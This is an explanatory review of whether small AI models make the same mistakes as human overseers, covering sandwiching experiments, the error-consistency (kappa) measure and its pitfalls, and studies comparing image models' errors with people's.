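# Do small AI models make the same mistakes as people, and can they stand in for human overseers?

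## Why small models replace people in experiments, and how shared mistakes are measured

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Developers today steer language models largely by training them on example answers people write and on people's choices between two outputs. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one, but it works less well once the task is too hard for the person checking it. Researchers have proposed remedies such as giving the overseer an AI assistant or having two AIs argue in front of a judge.

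These remedies are hard to test. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) noted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that no system yet exceeded human abilities across the board, so nobody could test oversight of such a system directly. Models now beat most people at many tasks, but direct tests are still difficult because an experimenter needs to know the right answers to grade an overseer. For an AI far beyond every available expert, there will often be nobody who can supply them. Researchers therefore build scaled-down versions of the problem, in which a weaker party supervises a stronger one and the experimenter knows the right answers. In many of these versions, the weaker party is a small AI model instead of a person.

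Using small models in place of people assumes that both make similar kinds of mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 30% of answers wrongly. If the errors are random, a strong model that learns from thousands of labels can average most of them out, but if they all lean one way, say towards answers that sound confident, the strong model can learn that bias. An oversight technique that works well with a small model whose errors are random might therefore fail with people whose errors are systematic, even if the small model and the people make equally many mistakes.

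### Sandwiching, with people and without them

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get expert-level work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and a lot of rubbish, and doctors would then check how they did. Researchers repeat the cycle with different techniques, hoping to find one that works on the first attempt and no longer needs the experts.

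Bowman and colleagues ran a reduced version with real people. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys took the place of the experts. Five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on school and professional subjects. Another five answered 100 questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. In each group, though, the researchers left out one participant who was too good without help. The one left out of the MMLU group scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and the one left out of the QuALITY group scored 89%, against 49%. Human overseers can therefore differ widely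 in skill, even among ten people whom one firm recruited for the same job, so anyone who says that a model makes the same mistakes as people has to specify which people.

Piloting a protocol for an experiment like this and then collecting enough human answers for a clear result usually takes several weeks. In the same year, Samuel Bowman, the paper's lead author, suggested a faster method called artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model takes the non-expert's part. Once a basic set-up exists, a team can try a new strategy in the few hours it takes to run the models. In one of Bowman's examples, a small model judges a debate between two more capable ones over exam questions. In another, a model that can read only a little text at a time cross-examines one that can read a whole long document but is not always trustworthy. Bowman meant this as a way to pilot techniques and said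 that sandwiching with people would stay the priority.

Bowman also saw a problem with using a small model in place of a person. If the two models are smaller and larger versions of the same assistant, it is unclear that their goals differ in any interesting sense, and the weak model's best strategy is the trivial one of asking the strong model for the answer and accepting it. Debate avoids this because one debater is instructed to defend a wrong answer, but that limits the tests to adversarial methods. One commenter argued that sandwiching was interesting because it involved getting a person's goals into the AI, which is missing if a small model merely ends up with better exam answers. This commenter wanted the small model to have a goal of its own, perhaps in a hidden instruction, that the large model has to learn. Another suggested a chess experiment in which a weak player takes advice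 from a strong engine that the experimenters have sabotaged. Bowman was not sure that learning from a noisy adviser was a problem specific to alignment.

The proposal also left open which other differences between models and people should affect how results are interpreted. One obvious candidate is whether small models make mistakes in the same places people do, but nobody in the exchange discussed it.

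The practice of using small models in place of people has still spread. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines the field's aim, without mentioning people, as finding protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. Its survey includes weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which has a weak model criticise a strong model's work instead of labelling it, describes the supervisor as "a weak human or model", which suggests that either could fill the role. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the more capable model stands in for the human expert, and the smaller, weaker one stands in for the AI being trained. That paper deals with work that people can still judge, but not as fast as models produce it.

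### What "small" means

A "small" model can mean one with few parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one with limited capability regardless of its parameter count, or one that an experimenter picks because it gets about as many answers right as a particular group of people. Writers on oversight easily switch between these meanings, and a result that holds for one may not hold for the others.

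A smaller model is not always less able. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had language models judge whether another model's written reasoning mentioned a given consideration, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human annotators more than the larger GPT-5.2-pro did. The paper's explanation is that the task depends more on following instructions than on raw capability. An experimenter who chose the "mini" model as the weaker judge for that task would have picked the better one. A model that counts as small in 2026 can also outperform the largest models of a few years earlier.

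Matched accuracy matters most when comparing errors. A model that is wrong three times as often as a person will make many mistakes the person doesn't, however alike they are otherwise. But matching accuracy only makes the number of errors equal. Two supervisors who each get 70 out of 100 questions right could share all 30 errors or none.

Developers now often train small models on the outputs of large ones, a practice known as distillation, and the small model can pick up the large one's mistakes along with its skills. If the weak supervisor in an experiment was distilled from the strong model it supervises, or from a closely related model, the two may share blind spots that a human supervisor would not have. The experiment would then understate how much an independent human could catch. It could also overstate this if people have a weakness that neither model has.

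Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when neither is descended from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time, and the rate was higher for more accurate pairs. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found something similar when three models diagnosed what students were getting wrong in maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with each other on 100 items, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the labels two human raters had settled on. The raters themselves had agreed only at about 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so the models' agreement with people was not unusually low. But the models agreed with one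 another much more than the raters had, so a second model's agreement with the first adds little evidence that either resembles a human.

### What "the same mistake" means

Two people taking the same multiple-choice exam may get the same questions wrong. When they do, they may also choose the same wrong option. They may also share a tendency, such as trusting any option that uses technical language, which shows up in their averages whether or not they get the same questions wrong.

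Error consistency, the most common measure in this literature, measures only whether two observers are right and wrong on the same items. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, objected that this ignores differences between mistakes that people care about. If one image classifier calls bears cats and another calls bears books, the two can fail on the same pictures, but few people would think the mistakes equally forgivable. Their own measure, misclassification agreement, counts how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong, again correcting for chance. Students who keep choosing the same wrong options probably share a misunderstanding or were misled by the question, while students who fail the same questions with different answers may just have found those questions hard.

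The two measures often give different results. Across pairs of image models and people, Xu and colleagues found many with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly corrupted pictures where both observers were usually wrong. They also found pairs with the opposite pattern, mostly where both were usually right. In a follow-up by Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, several models came close to the human level of agreement about which wrong label to give on mildly distorted pictures, but people still matched each other better than they matched the models in which pictures they got wrong. Misclassification agreement uses only shared errors, and there are so few of these on clear pictures that the figure means little.

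Making mistakes on the same kinds of images is a weaker resemblance than making them on the same individual images. A 2023 review, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, reports that the errors of convolutional image-recognition networks match those of humans and other primates across object categories and changes of viewpoint, but that networks and people get different individual images wrong.

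A person and a model can have the same bias without making any of the same mistakes. In a hypothetical test, each checks 100 AI answers, 50 in a confident tone and 50 in a hesitant one. Each misjudges 20 of the confident answers and 5 of the hesitant ones, so both are 75% accurate and four times as likely to misjudge a confident answer as a hesitant one. But they could misjudge entirely different answers, because each group of 50 is large enough to contain two separate sets of mistakes.

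Different oversight experiments need different kinds of resemblance between small models and people. A study of whether confident lying fools overseers may need only a model with the same bias as people. An experiment that trains a strong model on a supervisor's labels also needs the small model to make the same mistakes on the same items, because the strong model learns from those specific wrong labels. In a test of whether a second checker would catch the first one's mistakes, the result depends on whether both make mistakes on the same items.

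### The formula for error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave the measure its present form. They adapted Cohen's kappa, or κ, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to see how well two raters agree. The starting point is that two observers who are usually right will agree on most items by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So:

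expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an item here if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Independent observers would have a κ of 0. A κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative κ means that they tend to fail on different ones. Misclassification agreement uses the same fraction, but only over the items that both got wrong, where agreement means giving the same wrong answer.

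Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 questions right, a model gets 70 right, and they have 10 errors in common. Chance alone would give them 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 10 = 70 questions, an observed agreement of 0.70. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so κ = 0.08 / 0.38, or about 0.21. The model shares 10 of the person's 20 mistakes, but a model with 30 errors unrelated to the person's would share six on average by chance.

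Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive way to interpret κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They suppose that one observer copies the other's outcome, right or wrong, on some fraction of the items and is independent on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the fraction copied. If their accuracies differ, κ is that fraction multiplied by a correction factor. The factor is about 0.84 in the example, so a κ of 0.21 corresponds to a model that copies the person on a quarter of the questions.

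κ could not have reached 1 in this example either. The two observers agree most when all 20 of the person's errors are among the model's 30. They then differ only on the model's ten extra errors, so they agree on 90 of the 100 questions and κ is 0.28 / 0.38, or about 0.74. They agree least when they share no errors, which leaves agreement on 50 questions and a κ of about −0.32. Geirhos and colleagues show that, in general, observed agreement lies between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies (here 0.8 and 0.7).

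The textbook bands for κ, which call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", are of little use for judging whether 0.21 is high, because they grew out of work on how well raters agree about labels. A better yardstick is how consistent people are with each other on the same items. Xu and colleagues treat this human–human ceiling as a requirement, because a model's score has no meaning without it. On pictures so distorted that people can only guess, people's errors hardly match each other's, and no model could be expected to do better. The comparison slightly favors people, however, because, as Klein and colleagues point out, two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model, which allows their κ to be higher.

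Even a κ of 1 would not prove that a model works as a person does. Geirhos and colleagues compare Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list. Such a difference need not matter when a model stands in for an overseer on the items an experiment covers, because only its behaviour counts there. It starts to matter when researchers apply the result to harder tasks, where two methods that used to give the same answers may give different ones.

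### Where the measure misleads

With only 100 questions, the standard large-sample formula gives the worked example a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.41, so the true value might be close to zero or twice the estimate. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials each. That width is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 benchmark, which compared 52 image networks with human observers on distorted photographs.

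When they resampled the benchmark's trials, the gap between people and machines remained, but the ranking of the machines was less certain because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. The human study by Bowman and colleagues had 100 questions per task, which was enough to show that assistance helped but would have been far too few to tell whose mistakes resembled whose.

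High accuracy also makes κ hard to interpret. Klein and colleagues prove that if one observer is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does. For example, a model that gets all 100 questions right agrees with the person who scores 80 on 80 questions, which is exactly the expected number. κ is also low when the model is nearly perfect. If the model gets 99 right and the person makes the same one error, κ is still only about 0.08. On an easy test, κ will therefore fall as larger models approach full marks, even if people make all the same errors that the models still make.

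κ is limited in the same way whenever two accuracies differ a lot. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), where d is the difference between the two accuracies. A gap of 10 percentage points allows a κ of at most 0.80, and only when the accuracies are equally far above and below 50%, so the 80-and-70 pair above can reach only 0.74. With a gap of 50 points, the limit is 0.20.

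Some well-known comparisons had gaps larger than that. In the data that Geirhos and colleagues used, ten people recognised objects in line drawings with an average accuracy of 87%, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, managed 14%. With those accuracies, κ could not have exceeded 0.05. A value near zero was almost certain before anyone examined the errors, so it is weak evidence that people and the network see differently. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". One way to avoid this problem is to choose items on which people are right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues show that κ then equals the fraction copied, whatever the model's accuracy. This is at odds with their own advice to aim for 75%, which is more about keeping participants motivated and avoiding ceiling effects.

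Although unequal accuracy lowers κ, a shared leaning can raise it. In the invented example of confident and hesitant answers, suppose that the person and the model err independently within each group. On average, they will share 8 errors on confident answers and 0.5 on hesitant ones, for a total of 8.5, while the formula predicts 6.25. This difference gives a κ of 0.12, even though within either group one observer's mistakes don't help predict the other's. Similarly, if two exam candidates both tick C whenever they are stumped, they will both get every question that stumps them both wrong when the answer is A, B or D, even if they have no misunderstanding in common.

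Qian and colleagues think this explains part of the apparently strong consistency among image networks. They draw on signal detection theory, in which an observer forms an internal quantity, the decision variable, and gives one answer if it is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Two observers can have similar thresholds but unrelated decision variables, or different thresholds but related decision variables, and κ does not separate these two kinds of similarity. In their simulations, adding the same bias to both observers raised κ but did not change the correlation between the decision variables.

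Qian and colleagues then went back to the line drawings. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow categories, and the earlier analysis had averaged these into 16 broad ones, which biased the networks heavily towards some answers. When they replaced the averaging with a classifier fitted to the networks' internal activity, much of the unusually high agreement between networks disappeared.

Their alternative, decision variable correlation, compares the internal quantities directly, image by image. Brains and machines still differed on this measure. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys, the correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between monkeys and 43 image networks, and it was lower for networks that were better at recognising images. On the same recordings, κ was also higher between the monkeys (0.22) than between monkeys and networks (0.13). This gives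 some reassurance that κ is usable when accuracies are close and answers are not lopsided.

Two monkeys are a small sample, though, and nobody will have recordings of this kind from the human judges in an oversight experiment. An older version of the method needs only the observers' choices, but it can't handle more than two options, so it would suit a judge choosing between two answers but not an exam with four options per question.

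## Recognising objects: image models compared with people, picture by picture

Researchers have compared human and machine mistakes in unusual detail on the task of naming the object in a picture, though this task has little in common with overseeing an advanced AI. Laboratories have shown the same pictures to several people, published every answer, and run image models of very different sizes on those pictures. These data can show whether larger models make more human-like mistakes. They can also help separate the effect of size from that of other factors that usually increase with it, such as the number of training pictures.

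### Sixteen networks and ten observers

The 2020 study in which Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency is now old, but later work still starts from it. Its human answers came from earlier experiments, in which a person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Three of the four image sets were line drawings, black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people judged each of these sets, with 160 trials per person for the line drawings and the silhouettes and 1,280 for the cue-conflict images. Only two people judged the fourth set, which was ordinary colour photographs.

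The researchers tested sixteen convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. All had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The networks ranged from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to much deeper ones such as the 152-layer ResNet-152. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops. Its developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects.

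On the cue-conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and networks, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet, the oldest of the three. No person agreed with CORnet-S as much as even the least similar pair of people agreed with each other. The networks made much the same mistakes as one another. κ was 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, and 0.793 on the line drawings between two networks with different wiring and very different depths (121 and 18 layers). Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that combining several such networks may therefore help less than hoped, because a second network will often fail on the same images as the first.

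The low κ values between people and networks are partly a result of the scoring. An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as correct only if it named the shape. People named the shape on about 78% of the images and ResNet-50 on 18%, because it mostly went by texture. With accuracies that far apart, κ could not have exceeded about 0.12, and ResNet-50's κ was more than half of that. The experiment clearly shows that people and networks used different cues, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would find the same pictures hard if they used the same cue.

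On silhouettes, the mistakes of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more like people's, and accuracy explained about 25% of the variation in κ. On ordinary photographs, their mistakes were less like people's, and accuracy explained about 21%. On the cue-conflict images and the line drawings, there was no relation, and accuracy explained less than 0.5%.

Both trends are hard to interpret. People and networks both got around 96% of the photographs right, and κ tends to fall as a network's accuracy nears 100%. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks between 24% and 56%. At those accuracies, κ could be at most 0.19 for the weakest network and about 0.59 for the strongest, so the better networks had far more room to agree with people.

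The ResNets also allow a comparison of sizes within one design, though only on accuracy. Going from 18 layers to 152 raised accuracy on silhouettes from 47% to 56%, with dips on the way, but hardly changed it on line drawings, where every ResNet did worse than AlexNet. AlexNet was the oldest and simplest network but one of the better ones on line drawings, so an experimenter who wanted a "weaker" observer of them could not have chosen one by age and simplicity.

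### More training pictures and more parameters

All sixteen networks had learned from the same collection of photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models that differed in design, training method and number of training pictures, from one million to about a billion. The team also collected far more human data, with 85,120 trials from 90 people in a darkened laboratory. The pictures came in 17 sets, which included sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and twelve kinds of graded distortion, such as noise or reduced contrast. An earlier experiment with graded distortions had shown different pictures to different people, so its data could not be used to compare individual mistakes. The team repeated it, showing the same pictures to several observers. Most later work on the question uses the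 resulting public benchmark, model-vs-human.

The best models are now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. One of them, a vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures, exceeded the average human accuracy. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. But the number of training pictures mattered more than the design. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did better than a vision transformer trained on one million.

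The models' mistakes changed less than their accuracy. Models still failed on different pictures from people, and most of them, including those trained without labels, failed on the same pictures as one another. In many cases, agreement with people rose when the training set was ten to a thousand times larger, but only on some of the picture sets.

Three of the eight models in the benchmark that had learned without labels coped unusually well with some distortions. All three were versions of a method called SimCLR, and their advantage came from the way SimCLR alters its training pictures. When the team trained ordinary networks, with labels, on pictures altered in the same ways, those networks coped just as well. The SimCLR results are therefore not evidence that learning without labels leads to more human-like vision.

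*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, a much larger model than the previous largest vision transformer, which had 4 billion parameters. ViT-22B set records on every measure in the benchmark, but no single version set them all. Its developers had fine-tuned three versions on pictures 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 224-pixel version was the most accurate on distorted pictures, the 384-pixel version had accuracies closest to those of people, and the 560-pixel version had the highest κ. All three had the same number of parameters, so resolution alone changed how closely they matched people. The comparison with older models doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because ViT-22B had learned from about 4 billion pictures and most of the older models from far fewer.

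A smaller model soon did about as well. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) list a κ of 0.26 for the 384-pixel version of the 22-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open model with a small fraction of the parameters, trained on about two billion captioned pictures. Given the uncertainty that Klein and colleagues found in such scores, this is a tie. Both models were well below the average κ between people, which was 0.43.

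### Distortions that no model had seen

Blurred and noisy photographs are common on the internet, so a model trained on billions of web pictures may do well on a benchmark because it has seen similar distortions before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using six distortions that are unlikely to occur online. For example, they rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures, redrew them with short bent lines, or covered them with stickers cut from unrelated photographs. They applied each distortion at five strengths. Nineteen students classified the distorted pictures in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one.

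The best model got 67.5% right, against 55.2% for the best student and 47.0% for the average one. When stickers covered between 66% and 92% of the object, the best model recognised 53% of the pictures and the average student 29%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models relied partly on the background still visible between the stickers, while people hardly used it. If so, using the background made the models more accurate but also less like people.

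The κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the caption of the paper's plot, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that models had become better without becoming more human. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because each student saw different pictures. Each picture therefore has only one human answer, and we can't calculate how often two people would have failed on the same ones. A κ of 0.45 could be far below the κ between two people on these pictures or close to it.

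LAION-C offers clearer evidence on a practice that matters for oversight experiments, which is to choose a model whose accuracy matches that of people. One of the models, BEiT-v2-L, got 47.7% right overall, almost exactly the students' average. The match disappears when one looks at the distortions separately:

| Distortion | Average student | BEiT-v2-L |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 47.0% | 47.7% |
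| Geometric shapes drawn over the picture | 34.3% | 11.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 43.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 70.2% |

BEiT-v2-L would be a poor substitute for a student in any experiment where the kind of distortion matters, even though its overall score is within one percentage point of the students' score.

### Blurring the picture

Until 2026, the highest κ on the model-vs-human benchmark was 0.31, scored by Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and the loss of fine detail might explain its score. Another explanation was that learning to generate pictures leads to more human-like vision than learning to label them.

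They tested this explanation on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which does not generate pictures. Without retraining the model, they either shrank the pictures to Imagen's size and enlarged them again, or blurred them slightly. Wolff and colleagues report these results:

| Observer | Average κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, 384-pixel version | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 78% |
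| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring raised κ by 0.09 without changing the model's size, training data or objective. Almost every other model in the study also improved with some blur, then got worse with too much. An algorithm that searched for the filter that would raise κ most also found one that mainly keeps coarse detail. That filter reached a κ of 0.38, but the search used all the benchmark's pictures, so the score may be somewhat too high.

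Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect to the eye's optics and early visual processing, which discard fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. A filter built from earlier measurements of human sensitivity at that duration gave a κ of 0.365, nearly the same as the best blur. On this account, people and models made different mistakes partly because the models had fine detail that people lost.

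Lower accuracy can explain at most part of the rise in κ after blurring. Blurring may have allowed a higher κ by lowering the model's accuracy to nearer the human level. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible κ on the benchmark is 0.674 and that a model would need an accuracy of 67% to reach it. But Imagen's accuracy of 71% was about as close to the human average as the blurred model's 72%, and Imagen's κ was still 0.06 lower.

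This result is encouraging for anyone who needs a model that makes the same mistakes as people. It suggests that taking a capable model and withholding information that people don't have may work better than looking for a model that is weak in general. It is unclear how far this approach extends, because the blur imitates a glance of a fifth of a second and Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times. They expect that with more time people would make fewer mistakes, and that more of those would be lapses of attention, which no filter could reproduce. People who judge an AI's work usually have minutes or hours, and nobody has an equally simple description of what they fail to take in.

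### Mild and severe distortion

Averages over a whole benchmark mix pictures that people find slightly harder than usual with pictures that they can barely recognise. In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues separated these. They took 14 of the benchmark's picture sets, which gave them 65 combinations of distortion and strength, and measured how difficult each was for people:

difficulty score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted pictures − mean logit accuracy on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

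The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. A score far below zero means that the distortion made people much worse. Very different distortions can be compared on this scale, so a certain amount of blur counts as equal to a certain loss of coarse detail if both give the same score. The scores fell into four groups: pictures about as easy as undistorted ones, mildly distorted pictures, severely distorted pictures, and pictures on which people only guess. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparisons.

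They then tested 31 models of three types: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. They ranked the models by their agreement with people as a share of people's agreement with each other, using the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement.

The paper's abstract and introduction state opposite versions of one of its main findings, and the results support the abstract. The abstract states that convolutional networks agree with people more than vision transformers do on mildly distorted pictures, and less on severely distorted ones. On mild distortions, convolutional networks and vision-language models both ranked above vision transformers, except in the κ scores for blur. On severe distortions, vision transformers and vision-language models ranked above convolutional networks, whose κ fell almost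 to zero on very blurred or noisy pictures.

The vision transformers were therefore the least like people on mildly distorted pictures, although they were often the most accurate on clear ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape recognisable, so a network that relies on texture often gives the same answers as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortion would destroy the texture and make their answers differ. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but it would account for the reversal.

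The choice of measure can also change which model ranks as more human-like, as an older comparison shows. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, showed cue-conflict images to four vision transformers and a ResNet, all trained on the same photographs. The transformers had the higher κ with people, but the ResNet came closer to people on the same images when the researchers compared which wrong category each observer chose for which object.

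Despite these differences, no model in the study by Xu and colleagues came close overall to matching people's mistakes as well as people matched each other's. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures, probably because those pictures were already somewhat ambiguous. As distortion became more severe, mistakes varied more from person to person. If the same is true of oversight tasks, a single model could at best stand in for people on tasks of moderate difficulty, because on the hardest ones people would differ too much for there to be a typical overseer to imitate.

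The study also provides some evidence about the effect of model size, although it wasn't designed to. Convolutional networks come in families that share a design but differ in depth, such as the ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. Networks in the same family had similar patterns of agreement with people across the different distortions, and these patterns differed more between families. So making a network several times deeper changed its resemblance to people less than switching to another design did. The vision transformers showed no such grouping.

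Training data is a likely reason the vision-language models did so well. All the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers had trained on the same million or so ImageNet photographs, so data can't explain much of the difference between these two types. The vision-language models had trained on far more pictures, and also on text, and either could explain their lead.

### Silhouettes again, with frontier models

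Unlike the studies so far, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) measured the κ of the large commercial models that people now use as assistants against a human–human ceiling. It covered 45 models: 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seven open vision-language models with between 256 million and 8 billion parameters, and 15 image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers and can't answer in words. The study used four tests of how observers group what they see. In the test most relevant here, models had to name the objects in 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 study, and the study compared their mistakes with those of the same ten people.

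The people got 71.9% of these 80 silhouettes right, and the average κ between two of them was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four reached this human-to-human ceiling. All four were closed frontier models: Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.589, GPT-5.4 at 0.536, GPT-5.5 at 0.510 and GPT-5.4-Pro at 0.493. The other 30 models with above-human accuracy had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. A model's accuracy only weakly predicted how human its mistakes were, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

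Four models at the ceiling is a real change from the earlier studies, but it doesn't mean that these models resemble people more than people resemble each other. The ceiling is an average over pairs of people, whose κ values ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine, and those scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes were about as typical as those of the most typical people in the group, and about three quarters of the models scored at least as high as the least typical person. Whether a model counts as humanlike on this test depends on whether it has to resemble the average person or only fall within the range of individual people.

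Of the open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B made the most human-like mistakes, with a κ of 0.452, though it was not the most accurate. It has 7 billion parameters and got 70.0% right, slightly less than the people. Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics2-8B are about the same size and got more than 82% right, but their κ values were only 0.391 and 0.347. LLaVA-1.5-7B also had a higher κ than several far more capable closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On this test, a small model could replace an average person better than many large ones could.

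The study also casts some doubt on the old results for ResNet-50. In 2020, it recognised 54% of the silhouettes when researchers merged its narrow categories into broad ones. Athreya and Malladi used half of the silhouettes to work out what each category looked like in the network's internal activity, and their ResNet-50 then recognised 74% of the other 80. This was a smaller test, and the first half may have given the network too much help. Still, some of the apparent gap between people and older networks probably came from how researchers extracted an answer.

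### Size, training data and objective

The 45 models include several sizes of the same product, so one can compare small and large models that probably have much else in common. The developers of the closed models don't publish parameter counts, so those models are ordered below by product tier.

| Family, from smallest to largest | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM: 256M, 2B | 0.248, 0.303 | 43.0%, 72.2% |
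| Qwen2-VL: 2B, 7B | 0.333, 0.391 | 77.0%, 82.3% |
| GPT-5: Nano, Mini, standard | 0.292, 0.395, 0.470 | 69.6%, 78.7%, 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 0.324, 0.344, 0.372 | 81.8%, 83.5%, 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 0.427, 0.441, 0.431 | 75.0%, 68.8%, 82.5% |

In four of the five families, the larger models' mistakes were more like people's. Among the Claude models, size made no difference. The GPT-5 models are the most informative, because Mini and the standard version were equally accurate but their κ with people still differed by 0.075. The SmolVLM models are the least informative. The smaller one was so inaccurate that its κ with a person of average accuracy could not have exceeded about 0.46, while the larger one had almost no such limit, so the small rise in κ between them is little evidence that size matters.

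These are small differences for a test with 80 pictures. Klein and colleagues found wide uncertainty even with 400 trials, and a gap of 0.05 between two models could easily disappear on a different set of silhouettes. κ rose with model size in four of the five families, which is more persuasive than any single gap.

Differences between versions of the same product were larger than differences between sizes. Claude Opus went from 0.431 in version 4.5 to 0.589 in 4.6, then down to 0.329 in 4.7 and up to 0.389 in 4.8. Claude Sonnet fell from 0.471 in version 4.6 to 0.319 in version 5, while its accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. Anthropic hasn't explained what in its training could have caused these changes, and chance will have contributed. But anyone who finds that a model errs like people would have to test again after switching to the next version.

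The image encoders allow a cleaner comparison, because most of them use a transformer of about the same size and differ in how they learned. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, learned to label photographs, while CLIP-B/32 learned to match pictures with their captions. They were almost equally accurate on the silhouettes, at 76% and 75%, but κ with people was 0.218 for ViT-B/16 and 0.453 for CLIP-B/32. Something other than size and accuracy must explain the difference. It could be the captions or the pictures, since the two models learned from different collections.

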